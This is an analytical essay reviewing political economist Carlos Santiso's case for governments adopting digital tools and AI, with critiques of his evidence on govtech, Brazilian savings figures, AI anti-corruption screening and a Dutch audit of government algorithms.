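# Carlos Santiso's case for adopting AI in public administration

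## Who is Carlos Santiso, and what did he argue before the pandemic?

Carlos Santiso is a political economist who writes about how governments use digital technology. His central claim is that governments should use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work as well as regulate how others use it. He thinks they will benefit from it only if they have skilled staff, good data, suitable ways of buying technology and committed leaders. He has made this case in columns, essays and interviews, first as an official of development banks and later at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares the policies of its mostly wealthy member states and advises them. His main essays of 2018 and 2019 are about corruption and about start-ups that want to sell to the state, and they don't mention AI.

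Santiso began his career in the office of the French prime minister in 1995, then worked in Stockholm for an institute that supports democracy and elections, and from 2002 advised Britain's aid ministry on governance, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Carlos Santiso*. He then worked for three development banks, public lenders that finance projects in poorer countries. He managed governance work at the African Development Bank in Tunis from 2007 to 2011, then moved to the Inter-American Development Bank in Washington, where he eventually led the division for innovation in citizen services. In September 2018 he joined the Development Bank of Latin America (CAF) in Bogotá as director for digital innovation in government. He left CAF for the OECD, where he headed the division for digital, innovative and open government. By December 2025 he was a senior adviser, according to a conference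 programme, Global Government Forum's *2025 On Demand* (2025). The Parliament's *GovTech's World Congress Heads to Madrid* (2026) gave his full title in March 2026 as Senior Advisor on Digital Government and Artificial Intelligence at the OECD. Profiles that still call him head of division, including the OECD's own *Carlos Santiso* page, are out of date.

### The terms he uses

*Digital government* means redesigning how the state works and serves people around digital tools and data, which is harder than putting a form online. If parents must enter online a birth date that the civil registry already holds, the office has digitised the form without changing the procedure. A redesigned service would fetch the date itself, and might offer the child benefit before anyone applied.

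The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) breaks the idea into six dimensions. Governments score well if they plan for digital tools from the start, share data between agencies, supply common building blocks such as digital identity, open themselves to outsiders, design services around users and anticipate what people will need. The index measures policies and groundwork, not how many services are online or how many people use them, so a high rank is weak evidence that a country's services work.

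*Data governance* is the set of rules and responsibilities for collecting, checking, sharing and protecting data. These rules cover, for example, who may correct an address in the population register and which agencies may look it up. *Open data* are datasets that the government publishes for anyone to examine and reuse. The OECD adds that they must be free of charge and machine-readable, which excludes a scanned budget that no program can parse.

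*Govtech* refers to start-ups and small digital firms that build technology for public services, and to the policies that help governments buy from them. CAF used the word more broadly. *A govtech goldrush is underway in Latin America*, which Santiso and Zapata signed as CAF officials, presents the bank's definition, which covers the whole "ecosystem" in which governments work with start-ups and others on public problems.

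The word AI covers several techniques that a ministry could use on its file of past contracts. With *data analytics*, an analyst computes averages and flags every contract that cost three times the usual price, using a rule that a person chose and can explain. With *machine learning*, a program works out its own rule from examples, such as old contracts that auditors marked as clean or fraudulent, and then assigns each new contract a probability of fraud. It also learns to miss the kinds of fraud the auditors missed. *Generative AI*, the kind behind chatbots, produces text, images or code on request. It could summarise a contract or draft a letter to the supplier, but the summary could include a clause that isn't in the contract. Nearly everything Santiso described before 2020 was data analytics or plain record-keeping.

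### Blockchain against corruption

In March 2018, a few months before he left the Inter-American Development Bank, Santiso (2018) examined blockchain, then the most fashionable technology, in *Will Blockchain Disrupt Government Corruption?*. A blockchain is a record of transactions, and many parties hold copies of it. Each new block of entries carries a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry leaves a visible break. Santiso saw why that would appeal to an anti-corruption official. Bribery needs an opportunity, such as an official's power to quietly rewrite a land title or redirect a payment.

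He proposed using it to verify identities, register assets such as land and companies, and track risky transactions such as public contracts and cash benefits. He cited an OECD estimate that governments spend $9.5 trillion a year on contracts and big investment projects, and an estimate that corruption adds as much as 25 per cent to the cost of procurement contracts in developing countries. These estimates indicate the scale of the problem but are not evidence that his proposals would reduce it.

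His evidence for blockchain as a remedy was thin, and he was fairly candid about this in the essay, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review published. His three examples of national identity systems, in Jamaica, India and Estonia, did not encrypt identity data through blockchain. For tracking payments, he had little evidence beyond a World Food Programme pilot with Syrian refugees in Jordan. He had more examples for land registries. Georgia had begun to register titles on a blockchain, Sweden was testing the idea, and Honduras had tried and failed.

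The essay is strongest when it contrasts Georgia with Honduras. Santiso drew on Michael Graglia of the think tank New America, who attributed Georgia's progress to a land registry that already worked reasonably well before anyone added a blockchain. Graglia's preconditions included accurate existing data, digitised registries and a reliable digital identity system. Many developing countries lack these. Santiso therefore concluded that the countries with the most to gain would find the technology hardest to use, and that a state with a weak registry should spend its money on fixing it.

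That conclusion is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same essay. Early on, he wrote that blockchain removes opportunities for falsification and the need for intermediaries, but later he wrote that someone will always have to check what goes in. The later statement is right, because a blockchain protects an entry only after somebody has made it. If a clerk takes a bribe to register the wrong owner, the false record is unusually hard to correct. A government blockchain may not be decentralised in practice, either. Santiso reported that the writer Don Tapscott expected a single agency to control the master ledger in most cases, and citizens would then have to trust that agency much as they did before. Santiso still ended by urging governments to experiment at once, which by his own reasoning was decent advice for Sweden but poor advice for Honduras.

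### The 2019 column on govtech

A year later, now at CAF, Santiso (2019) warned in *The govtech Latin America needs*, a column published by Project Syndicate on 27 February 2019, that Latin America risked falling behind as richer economies went digital. He considered the problem most urgent in public administration. He pointed out that the most competitive economies, among them South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, also have the most modern public administrations, and called this "no accident". He may be right, but the causation could easily run the other way, since rich countries can afford good administration, and the column offers no evidence to separate the two explanations.

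His diagnosis of the market is more specific. Governments worldwide spend over $400 billion a year on technology for public administration, by a figure he gave without a source, and large technology companies take most of the business. Small firms with useful products exist. He named MuniDigital in Argentina, which helps municipalities manage their services with up-to-date data, and Linte in Brazil, which automates documents. Opening the market to firms like these would, he argued, bring more competition and more attention to the people who use the services. He urged governments to act on three fronts:

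- **Buying.** Governments should change their procurement rules so that start-ups can get in, with lower entry barriers and a shorter sales process. Colombia and Spain were testing innovation as a criterion in tenders, and several countries had set up laboratories inside government to try out new products.
- **Survival.** Start-ups often die in the "valley of death", the early period when a product exists but brings in no revenue. Santiso wanted legal, tax and contractual measures to carry them through it. His example was a new Chilean law that set a firm 30-day deadline for paying small and medium-sized firms. A company with three months of cash cannot wait six months for a ministry to settle an invoice, however good its software.
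- **Finance.** Venture capital funds distrust companies whose customer is the state, because such companies take longer to become competitive. Santiso thought they needed investors willing to wait three to five years, and wanted public funds to supply the first money, as Britain's GovTech Catalyst Fund did.

All three proposals deal with the supply of technology. The column does not discuss whether an agency's data are accurate or whether its staff could run the technology they bought, although these factors had decided the outcome in his land-registry cases a year earlier. It also does not mention the risk of favouritism, which an anti-corruption specialist might have raised. Flexible tenders give officials more discretion, and a government that finances a start-up and then buys from it has reasons to favour it. Public money for govtech was also closely related to his employer's business.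 CAF's small digital team advised governments and helped arrange loans to them, and by mid-2020 it had launched an investment fund of its own.

Some figures on govtech's results appear in an article that the European Business Review reprinted from the World Economic Forum, with a byline that gives Santiso's CAF job title but no name. In 2018, according to that article, the Brazilian firm Gove saved the ten cities on its platform an average of 6 per cent of their budgets, and Visor Urbano, a permit and planning system in Guadalajara, Mexico, contributed to a 20 per cent rise in local taxes. The figures are promising, but the article doesn't explain how they were calculated, and "contributed to" could mean most of the rise or very little of it. Visor Urbano is also an awkward example for the column, which lists it among the start-ups, because the article describes it as the city's own spin-off.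 If so, the example partly shows that a capable city government can build such systems itself.

By the end of 2019, Santiso's argument had also become political. A 30-peso rise in Santiago's metro fare had set off violent protests, and in *Can Digital Transformation Restore People's Trust?*, Santiso (2019) traced the anger to expectations that had grown faster than incomes. In *It's Make or Break Time for GovTech Investments*, a companion post published two days earlier, Santiso (2019) saw bureaucracies that had once tended to hand technology over to big companies growing more willing to try new ways of working. Better services might ease some of the protesters' anger, but they would do little about persistent inequality, which he listed among its causes.

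### Honduras and Colombia

Santiso's essays drew on projects he had worked on. In *Doing good with data*, an interview for the civil-service news site Global Government Forum, Hunt (2020) describes two that matter for Santiso's later argument.

One project used data to direct police forces in Honduras and make them more accountable. In such schemes, officers usually log the time and place of each crime, analysts look for clusters, commanders send patrols there, and superiors use the same figures to question the commanders about results. Hunt writes that the Honduran project lowered homicide rates, but she doesn't quote Santiso on this and gives no figures, dates or comparison. Her interview therefore supports the claim that he worked on the project, but not that the project saved lives. Killings can fall for other reasons, such as a truce between gangs or a change in drug routes. A better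 test would compare districts that adopted the method with similar districts that did not, over the same months. It would also use death counts from outside the police, because a force that answers for its own crime figures has a motive to understate them.

The other was a public website, led by Colombia, that tracks government investment projects in real time, so a resident who reads that a road is 80 per cent complete can go and check. Other countries copied the platform, and Costa Rica and Paraguay used it to monitor COVID-19 funds, but the interview has no evidence on whether it reduced theft or waste. Santiso told Hunt that systems like these go wrong because officials often type the data into Excel by hand and make many mistakes, and "if you put garbage in, you get garbage out." He had quoted the same warning about blockchain two years earlier. It is probably the most consistent point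 in his early work, and it applies directly to machine learning.

### What counts as his view

Santiso signed the columns, so the claims in them are his. The OECD treats posts on its AI website the same way, with a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' alone. In interviews, only his quoted words can be attributed to him, not the interviewer's narration, as the homicide claim shows.

Institutional reports need more careful attribution, because a manager's name can appear on a text that other people wrote. In one open-government report, the OECD credits the division "led by Carlos Santiso" with the work but names Charlotte Denise-Adam as the lead drafter. It is fair to assume that Santiso found the report acceptable, since he was responsible for the division, but not to quote its sentences as his own words. For another OECD report, which CAF helped make possible while he still worked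 there, he and colleagues provided "guidance, contributions and input". Government delegates may also comment on OECD papers before publication, which can lead drafters to remove blunt opinions or add compromises.

Some OECD work on his subject does not name him. Four staff members wrote the 2026 index paper under Gillian Dorner, the acting head of his former division, and a committee of member governments approved it. The OECD (2026) credits its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* to a different division, under another acting head, Valerie Frey.

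When a column by Santiso agrees with a report from the division he ran, the agreement is not independent confirmation, because he was involved in both. A hurried reader could also mistake the posts he wrote as a CAF official in December 2019 for the OECD's opinion, because CAF's website now lists his later OECD title above them.

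## Why does he want governments to use AI, and what did COVID-19 add?

The pandemic gave Santiso a reason for urgency that his 2019 column on start-ups had lacked. Offices closed, and a ministry that kept its files on paper could do little until they reopened. In April 2020, Santiso called the crisis "a kind of global audit of our digital resilience" in *The Urgency to Strengthen our Digital Resilience* (Santiso, 2020). *Digital resilience* is a state's ability to keep working through a crisis because its services and staff can operate online. He said this requires online procedures, reliable internet connections, and staff with the skills and equipment to work from home.

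Four months later, Santiso used this to argue for faster reform in *Resetting the state for the post-COVID digital age*. The crisis had shown which states were prepared. Estonia, he wrote, moved its whole bureaucracy to remote work within days. For the rest, the harm from not going digital now exceeded the risks of doing so, because paper offices, which had once seemed the safer choice, stopped working in lockdown. This weakened resistance to reform. He argued that officials guard their data because information gives them power, but that an emergency makes it harder for them to refuse to share it. Governments could then push through reforms that had been stuck for years, such as digital identity, electronic signatures and platforms for exchanging data between agencies.

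Santiso's argument is weakest where he weighs the harm of a paper-based state against the risks of AI, because he estimated neither. That harm was also greatest during lockdown, when people couldn't leave home. It may still outweigh the risks in normal times, but evidence from a lockdown can't show that.

Figures from Brazil, his main example, allow a rough check on whether reform sped up during the pandemic. According to the Ministério das Comunicações' *Comunicado Interministerial* (2020), a government bulletin, the federal government digitised 251 services between March and June 2020, or about 63 a month. Officials counted roughly 800 since January 2019, which leaves about 550 for the fourteen months before the pandemic, or 39 a month. On these figures, the pace rose by about 60 per cent. But the secretary for digital government, Luis Felipe Monteiro, gave a figure of only 150 for March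 to June, which would mean the pace fell by nearly a fifth, from about 46 services a month to about 38. Use of the government's portal rose more sharply, according to the bulletin, from 4.6 million people in January to 12.1 million in June. Many of them needed emergency aid and had to apply for it online.

That aid programme also shows the risk side of Santiso's comparison. Paulo Uebel, the economy ministry official responsible for digital government, told the news site Congresso em Foco that the government had paid people based on what they declared and checked afterwards, to get the money out quickly. Brazil's federal audit court warned that at least 8.1 million people might have received the aid improperly. Paying fast and correcting later may well have been the right decision in 2020, but the comparison should include the errors.

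In July 2020 Santiso told Hunt that the ambition of reforms sometimes exceeds what an administration can carry out, and that in developing countries "patience and endurance is best". This is hard to reconcile with an essay that has a section called "Press reset and fast forward". A crisis can weaken political resistance, but it doesn't fix a shortage of trained people. Luis Tejerina of the Inter-American Development Bank gave an example in *Can Latin America Find a Faster Path to Digital Government?*, a panel of written comments by Pacheco, Santiso and colleagues. He wrote that a government can legalise telemedicine overnight but can't train a health workforce that quickly, and that by one estimate Chile alone was short of about 3,500 digital health specialists.

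### The proposal for a World Data Organization

In the same panel, Santiso wrote that the time had "probably come for a World Data Organization". Governments were using data from telephone companies to trace contacts and follow people's movements without agreed international standards. He told Hunt that the new body would have a mandate to oversee such standards. In September, Santiso (2020) added an economic reason in *The Great Digital Accelerator*. Europe and the United States disagreed on how to regulate data and digital companies, and their agreement on data transfers had just collapsed.

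He did not say which countries would join, what the standards would require, or what would happen to a government that broke them. A voluntary forum would be fairly easy to set up but would probably change little, while a body with binding powers would need the consent of the same governments whose disagreements made him want one. Others have proposed similar bodies under the same name, including the political-risk analyst Bremmer in *Why we need a World Data Organization. Now* and Wang in *A World Data Organisation needed to avoid rules-based disorder*. Wang called for a "Bretton Woods for data", after the 1944 conference that founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

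### What the Brazilian figures measure

The August essay contains Santiso's most concrete evidence that digitalisation saves money. Bureaucracy cost Brazil between 1.45 and 2.76 per cent of GDP. The country had digitised 768 services since January 2019, "representing US$440 million in savings", and the economy ministry expected digitalisation to save the government up to US$60 million a year. It is puzzling that this forecast is much smaller than the savings already reported.

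The larger figure probably comes from Monteiro. In Serpro's *O Governo digital é bom para todos*, an article by the federal government's IT company, he put the saving from 802 services at R$2.2 billion, which is US$440 million at five reais to the dollar. He counted staff, office space and the hours citizens no longer spent getting a service. In a second interview, Serpro's *Brasil digital reconquistará a confiança dos brasileiros*, he split a slightly lower total of R$2 billion a year into R$500 million for the administration and R$1.5 billion for society, and said citizens also saved 150 million hours. If society's share consists entirely of saved time, he was valuing an hour at R$10.

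About three quarters of the US$440 million saving never reaches the treasury. It still benefits people, who spend less time in queues, but the government can't use it to fund a hospital. A reader of Santiso's essay would not guess that most of the saving is people's time rather than public money.

Citizens' time explains most but not all of the gap between the two savings figures. The administration's own share, R$500 million, is about US$100 million a year, still more than the US$60 million forecast. The origin of that forecast is unclear, and it may cover fewer services or use another exchange rate. The government's other published forecast, which Monteiro and Uebel both cited, is far higher, at R$38 billion over five years, or roughly US$1.5 billion a year. It includes money the state would stop losing to errors and fraud. These two official forecasts for the same policy differ by a factor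 of 25, so neither is a safe basis for a budget.

Santiso cites "recent estimates" of the cost of bureaucracy, but his lower bound probably comes from a 2010 calculation by FIESP, the federation of industries of São Paulo. In *Xô, bureaucracy!*, Steinbruch (2010), a FIESP vice-president, put the cost at R$46.3 billion a year, or 1.47 per cent of GDP. Canzian (2010), in *Bureaucracy costs R $ 46 billion and encourages informality*, reported that FIESP had combined existing surveys and compared Brazilian companies' costs with those in twelve other countries. The origin of the upper bound, 2.76 per cent, is unclear.

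At the exchange rate in Canzian's article, R$46.3 billion was about US$26 billion, and 2.76 per cent of the same GDP would be about US$49 billion. The US$440 million saving is therefore between 0.9 and 1.7 per cent of the claimed cost, and the US$60 million forecast is at most about 0.2 per cent. The comparison is crude because the real lost almost two thirds of its value against the dollar between 2010 and 2020, but no reasonable correction would bring either figure near the claimed cost.

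The two sides of the comparison also measure different things. FIESP counted what bureaucracy costs companies. Much of that came from taxes, which took firms 2,600 hours a year to pay, compared with 216 in OECD countries. Monteiro counted what the state and its citizens save when a work card or a pension claim goes online. A country could digitise every service without changing its 63 taxes. Santiso treats cutting red tape as part of the reform, but his savings figure doesn't measure it.

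The Brazilian figures are evidence for digitisation, which is the groundwork for AI, but none of this money is a return on AI itself. A digital work card saves a worker a trip because the record is online, and no program has to predict or write anything. Measuring what AI adds would require comparing online services that use it with ones that don't.

### How AI moved to the centre

In Santiso's 2020 essays, AI is one tool among many. That September, he discussed AI and the data economy together as the third priority of Spain's digital agenda, and mostly as an economic opportunity. In the CAF report *Govtech y el futuro gobierno*, he and Ortiz de Artiñano concluded from the pandemic that governments should digitise faster, with start-ups as allies.

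In June 2022, Santiso spoke about AI in government at a European Commission conference in Brussels. He wrote up his remarks in a first-person essay, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2022). In it, he says he led CAF's work on AI in the public sector, which included a report by the bank. He also draws on a joint OECD and CAF report about AI in Latin American and Caribbean governments. These two institutional reports mark the point at which AI became a separate programme in his career.

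In the essay he distinguishes four roles for governments: they bring people together around a strategy, finance research and companies, regulate, and are "prime users" of AI. He thought the debate concentrated on regulation and the digital economy and neglected how the state could use AI in its own offices. He gives no figures for how much AI governments use, so "prime" is better read as "important" than as "largest".

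The roles affect one another more than he acknowledges. A tax office that has struggled to get a supplier to explain its risk model will probably write better rules about explanations. But a government that depends on a system also has a motive to regulate it leniently.

Santiso expects three benefits from the state's own use of AI. The first is *efficiency*, from automating tasks. His essay mentions CitizenLab, a Belgian start-up whose software sorts thousands of comments from public consultations by topic, so that officials can see what people care about. Zinnbauer (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption* that a consultation on a new Chilean constitution drew more than 280,000 comments, which people had to classify by hand in a very short time. The software could still misclassify an unusual but important comment, so somebody should read a sample.

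*Effectiveness* means better decisions and results through better predictions. Zinnbauer describes Forest Foresight, a system that its developers say can predict illegal deforestation months ahead. In a trial in Gabon, it helped park rangers carry out 34 enforcement actions and stop an illegal gold mine. This is a good example of what Santiso means, though it is unclear how many actions the rangers would have carried out with their usual patrols.

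*Responsiveness* means services that fit the person who needs them. Panama's ROSA, which Santiso had described in April 2020, was a health assistant on WhatsApp. It used AI to assess patients and could pass them to a virtual office, where doctors decided whether to send an ambulance or refer them to a hospital. He didn't report how often ROSA directed patients to the wrong care, which is the most important measure for a medical service.

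The 2022 essay has no figures for any of the three benefits. Most of it is about what governments must have in place first.

### Does AI help to find corruption?

Santiso worked on corruption long before he took up AI, and his claims about using AI against it are specific enough to test. In the 2020 panel he wrote that oversight agencies in Colombia and Brazil were using AI to uncover irregularities. He told Hunt that officials had discovered corruption months late after earlier disasters but could now detect it "almost live". His example was the arrest of Bolivia's health minister in May 2020 on suspicion of corruption over overpriced ventilators. The interview does not connect that arrest with AI or any other data tool.

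Tools of this kind start from public purchasing records, which show who bid, at what price, how long the tender stayed open and who won. The agency may link these to other files, such as company ownership, insolvencies and political donations. A program then looks for red flags, such as a single bidder, a very short deadline, a price far above what other hospitals paid, or a supplier founded last month. A person can set the rules, or a machine-learning program can score each contract based on past cases or on how much it differs from other contracts. Investigators open the highest-scoring files first. Zinnbauer sees an advantage over fixed rules, at least in principle, because the agency can adjust the flags as fraudsters learn to avoid them.

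A flagged contract deserves a closer look, but the flag doesn't prove corruption. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 contracts, of which 1,000 are corrupt, with a tool that catches 90 per cent of the corrupt ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag 900 corrupt contracts and 4,950 clean ones, so about 85 per cent of its alarms will be false. The tool would still help investigators a great deal, because they would have fewer than 6,000 files to open instead of 100,000. But if the agency published the list, it would be accusing thousands of honest suppliers. The pandemic made false alarms more likely. Santiso mentioned companies that suddenly switched from baking bread to making masks, and an honest baker with a new product, a high price and no competitors would trigger most of the flags above.

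In *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022) said one of their main worries was false accusations, because the stigma remains even after the error is corrected. They wrote before ChatGPT and reported no experiment, so their paper is best read as an early overview of the problems. Their point about data still holds. Corruption is hidden, so nobody has a reliable list of corrupt and honest officials on which to train a program. A Brazilian project called MARA used past convictions to calculate corruption scores for individuals. If prosecutors had targeted the government's opponents and spared its allies, a program trained on their record would reproduce that bias.

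Köbis and colleagues also argued that it matters who runs the tool. A government that combines bank statements, property transfers and private purchases to catch corrupt officials, as China did in its "Zero Trust" project, can use the same system against its critics. They were more hopeful about tools for citizens and journalists, such as Ukraine's Dozorro, which flags risky tenders to the public, and Rosie, a Brazilian program that posted politicians' suspicious expense claims on Twitter. In April 2020, Santiso had also praised Dozorro, for tracking the prices of COVID-19 tests. But his claim about Colombia and Brazil concerns official oversight agencies, which don't fit neatly into either group. An audit office is a much safer place for such a system than a ministry, but only if the president can't dismiss the auditors.

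By 2025 there was more evidence, and Zinnbauer, in a brief for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre in Norway, found it mixed. Agencies had discontinued several early tools or failed to extend them, partly because of poor data and lack of money. He doubted that AI would reduce corruption by taking decisions away from officials. Automated systems in Michigan denied unemployment benefits to thousands of people entitled to them, and he thinks officials need some discretion to treat unusual cases fairly.

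The best support for Santiso's claim comes from Peru. Investigators there use AI to screen a growing volume of reports about suspicious financial transactions, and according to Zinnbauer they doubled the rate of cases they could refer to prosecutors. This is close to what Santiso said in 2020, and it makes his claim credible for finding suspicious cases. Whether corruption then falls depends on the prosecutors. Zinnbauer warns that no such technology will succeed where its intended users profit from corruption, and a prosecutor who does can ignore the cases investigators refer.

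## What does he say governments need first, and which risks does he name?

In his 2022 essay for the OECD, Santiso says governments need three things before they rely on AI. The first is a strategy with committed leaders behind it. The second is what he calls the three Ps (people, partnerships and procurement). The third is *algorithmic accountability*, meaning that those who build, buy or use an algorithm must answer for its effects. In July 2020 he had given a bleaker list of obstacles, including bad data, short staff contracts and low tax revenue. Most of these barely appear in the essay.

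### Strategy and leadership

Santiso complains that some national AI strategies are little more than lists of principles or projects. He prefers Colombia's, which includes objectives with specific actions, measurable goals, responsible bodies, time frames, funding and a means of monitoring progress. For example, a ministry's promise to use AI to speed up pension claims means little without a measurable target, such as a decision within ten days, a date for meeting it, a responsible agency, funding and someone to check progress.

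His praise draws on OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), which compares six Latin American strategies. Only Colombia's had clear funding and a monitoring instrument. Brazil's had hardly any measurable goals beyond using AI in at least 12 public services by 2022. Chile's gave a start date for each action but no deadline.

Colombia's strategy also had the president's backing. According to the OECD's *Building key governance capacities*, a chapter of the same report, the strategy was a policy document that secures support and funding from all levels of government, and it made an AI office in the presidency responsible. Mexico launched the region's first AI strategy in March 2018, but much of the country's digital government work stopped after a new administration took over in December. The OECD and CAF could not find out whether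 the strategy was still in force. Santiso is right that leaders matter, but even a well-monitored strategy is vulnerable at the next election if it depends on a president.

By early 2022 Colombia had carried out only part of its plans. In October 2021 it launched a mission of ten experts to advise on AI, including its effects on jobs. The task force that would speed up the strategy and monitor AI projects in public bodies was still being designed. OECD/CAF ranked Colombia and Uruguay as the region's leaders, with approaches "implemented to some extent", but cautioned that the six elements do not guarantee success. Santiso repeated the praise but left out this caution. On this evidence Colombia had a well-designed strategy, but it was too early to tell whether it worked.

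Santiso was also judging work he was involved in. CAF, where he was then a director, supported both the task force and the expert mission, and he had contributed to the report he later cited.

### People, partnerships and procurement

Santiso wants officials to understand what AI can do, though he doesn't expect them all to become experts. His example is Elements of AI, a free Finnish course for citizens and public servants. An official who has taken a course like this should be able to ask a supplier what data a program was trained on and how often it is wrong. She still couldn't build or repair the program, so agencies need specialists too. Argentina's training programme had separate tracks for programmers, data leads and AI project managers.

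In an OECD survey, digital government officials in only a few Latin American countries thought that public servants understood AI and its limits. Most existing courses taught technical skills, often to particular groups of staff.

Understanding an AI system may not be enough, because officials also have to be willing to overrule it. Spanish police followed the risk score from a program on gender-based violence in 95 per cent of cases, according to Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues in *Governing with AI*, a 2026 policy brief from the University of Ottawa and IVADO, a Montreal research consortium. They treat this as overreliance, which it could be, but officers would also agree with a very accurate score most of the time. Either way, their advice to teach staff how to recognise when a system is likely to fail and what to do then is sensible.

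Partnerships give an agency skills it lacks. Few cities employ anyone who could write a program like CitizenLab's, which sorts residents' comments by topic. A city can work with the start-up instead of hiring a research team, but somebody on its staff has to judge whether the sorting makes sense. Santiso also recommends prizes, and longer collaborations such as Chile's Data Observatory.

Procurement, the third P, is how the state buys. An ordinary tender describes a finished product and compares bids on it, which works well for standard goods such as office chairs. An agency often can't know whether an AI program will work on its own records until it tries the program, so it does better to describe its problem, pay for a small trial and buy more only if the trial succeeds. Santiso credits Chile's Public Procurement Innovation Directive with helping officials use newer methods like this. He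 adds that clarifying existing rules is sometimes enough. In the United States, the TechFAR Handbook explains how the country's 2,000 pages of procurement regulations already allow agencies to work with start-ups and develop a service in rounds with its users. He gives no figures on whether agencies in either country bought better technology as a result.

Santiso concedes that outside expertise has to be matched by expertise inside government, or officials can't work properly with their partners and suppliers. An agency therefore can't make up for weak staff by buying or partnering more. Yet he thinks start-ups are especially useful to cities, and in his interview with Hunt he had described a gap between the capabilities of central and local government. If that gap exists, he is recommending start-ups most strongly to the governments least able to judge what they sell.

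### Bad data and weak states

Santiso's warning about officials who type data into Excel by hand also concerned staffing. He told Hunt that cleaning the data is tedious but essential. By her account, he also said that many countries rely on short-term contracts instead of investing in permanent officials and appointing them on merit, "so the incentives are not always there". For example, an analyst on a one-year contract has little reason to spend it correcting addresses, because most of the benefit will come after the contract ends.

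Many African and Latin American governments are also short of money. Their tax revenue is often below 20 per cent of GDP, and Santiso said people were asking these states to deliver without the means. He advised governments to be ambitious, "but not too much so", and to time reforms around elections and other political constraints.

These obstacles are much harder to remove than the ones in the 2022 essay. A government can open a course or rewrite its tenders within a year or two, but building a professional civil service takes far longer, and a government can't raise taxes through an AI strategy. The essay puts data strategy and funding in a closing list of other topics to consider, which is odd because Santiso had warned for years that bad data produces bad results. He first gave these remarks to an audience in Brussels, which may explain the placement, although his main example was still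 Colombia.

### The risks he names

Santiso says data should represent the whole society, or AI will produce bias and exclude people. A program trained on past cases can copy the bias of whoever chose them, as with Brazil's corruption scores. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a Dutch audit report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, explains how the bias can then grow. If inspectors once concentrated on people who hid from the benefits office that they lived with a partner, a program trained on the inspectors' files will be best at finding that kind of fraud. If women commit it more often than men, the program will send inspectors mainly to women, who will then have more recorded offences. Other people, such as those who never deal with the state online, may be missing from the files.

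He also worries about decisions that nobody can explain. If governments neglect accountability, he writes, they will lack citizens' trust and face major risks when problems come to light. Trust matters a great deal to his argument because in 2019 he presented digital services as a way to win it back.

Santiso named three global challenges to Hunt: inequality, distrust and corruption. He feared that the digital revolution would widen the gap between countries and within them. He also said that Latin American institutions reflect a very unequal distribution of power, and that reforms may not last unless they deal with the cause. Accountability for algorithms, his main remedy in 2022, can't do much about inequality. An auditor can compare how a benefits program treats its applicants, but will not find the people who never applied because they had no internet connection.

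### Making agencies answer for their algorithms

Canada applies its version of the remedy before an agency uses a system. Its Directive on Automated Decision Making requires an agency whose system may produce automated decisions to fill in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a risk score, which determines the precautions the agency must take. A tool that sorts incoming mail would presumably score far lower than one that helps decide on visas.

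The weakness is that the agency answers questions about its own project, and a high score means more work for it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) later found a similar problem with the risk categories in European law. The 70 public bodies it covered had 433 AI systems and an incentive to classify them as low risk. For more than half of the systems, the bodies had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5 per cent of the systems were in the public register.

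Régis and colleagues would require agencies to publish their impact assessments. They also want people to be able to challenge decisions, as the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has proposed with an "AI objection" that would have a human reconsider an automated decision. By their count, only 35 countries have rules on redress for people harmed by a government AI system. Santiso includes ombudsmen among the bodies that should work together on accountability, but he writes mostly about auditors and regulators and says very little about people who have lost a benefit.

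### What failed in the Netherlands

Santiso's evidence that governments need more accountability is a Dutch audit, in which six of nine government algorithms failed basic requirements. The auditors had to write the requirements themselves in 2021, because the government had none. They cover who is responsible for the algorithm, the quality of its model and data, privacy, and the security of the computer system. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any important point. The Algemene Rekenkamer, as the Court of Audit is called in Dutch, reported these results:

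| Task | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed: the agency could not check its supplier's algorithm |
| Forecast where and when crime will occur | Machine learning | Failed: no bias checks, no privacy assessment, more data than needed |
| Find out whether a migrant is already registered | Search function | Failed: no clear agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
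| Assess COVID-19 grants for businesses | Risk model | Failed: weak control over staff access |
| Award rent benefit | Decision tree | Failed: weak control over staff access |
| Assess state pension claims | Decision tree | Failed: weak control over staff access |
| Judge medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed |
| Send traffic fines to the right address | Data matching | Passed |
| Flag possible errors in welfare payments | Data matching | Passed |

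Seven of the nine audited algorithms were technically simple, and both of the complex ones failed. Most readers wouldn't use the term AI for one of the simple ones, a decision tree that applies the rent-benefit law. Santiso cites the audit in an essay about AI without mentioning that most of the algorithms were simple, so his readers will probably picture nine AI systems. The auditors also deliberately chose algorithms that were risky and had a large effect on people, so the result doesn't show how often the Dutch government's algorithms fail overall.

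An algorithm could also fail the audit without having harmed anyone. All six bodies that failed were unable to tell whether only the right employees could see the data or change the algorithm. This is an ordinary computer security problem, which the auditors had been reporting across government for years. It can still be serious, because an employee who could quietly change the rules of the Dutch benefits system could change who gets paid. That system, which includes rent benefit, pays €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a record of the government's answers to parliament.

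The office responsible for passport photos had a supplier develop and run its algorithm, without clear terms in the contract. As a result, the office didn't know which features of a photo the algorithm used, and couldn't rule out that the algorithm rejected some groups' photos more often. The government replied that the algorithm only checks things like whether the head is centred and the eyes are level, and that an official makes the decision. That limits the possible harm, but the algorithm relies partly on contrast between pixels, so it could plausibly work less well for some skin tones, and the office had no way to find out.

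The police also disputed the auditors' result. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the police system divides an area into 125-metre squares. For each square, it counts recent crimes of a given type and known suspects living nearby over twelve weeks, then estimates the chance of another such crime. Neighbourhoods that the police had watched more closely could therefore attract still more patrols. The auditors didn't show that this had happened, but they faulted the police for not checking. In its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government said that the auditors had judged 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective, and that most of the others existed but the police had not documented them well enough.

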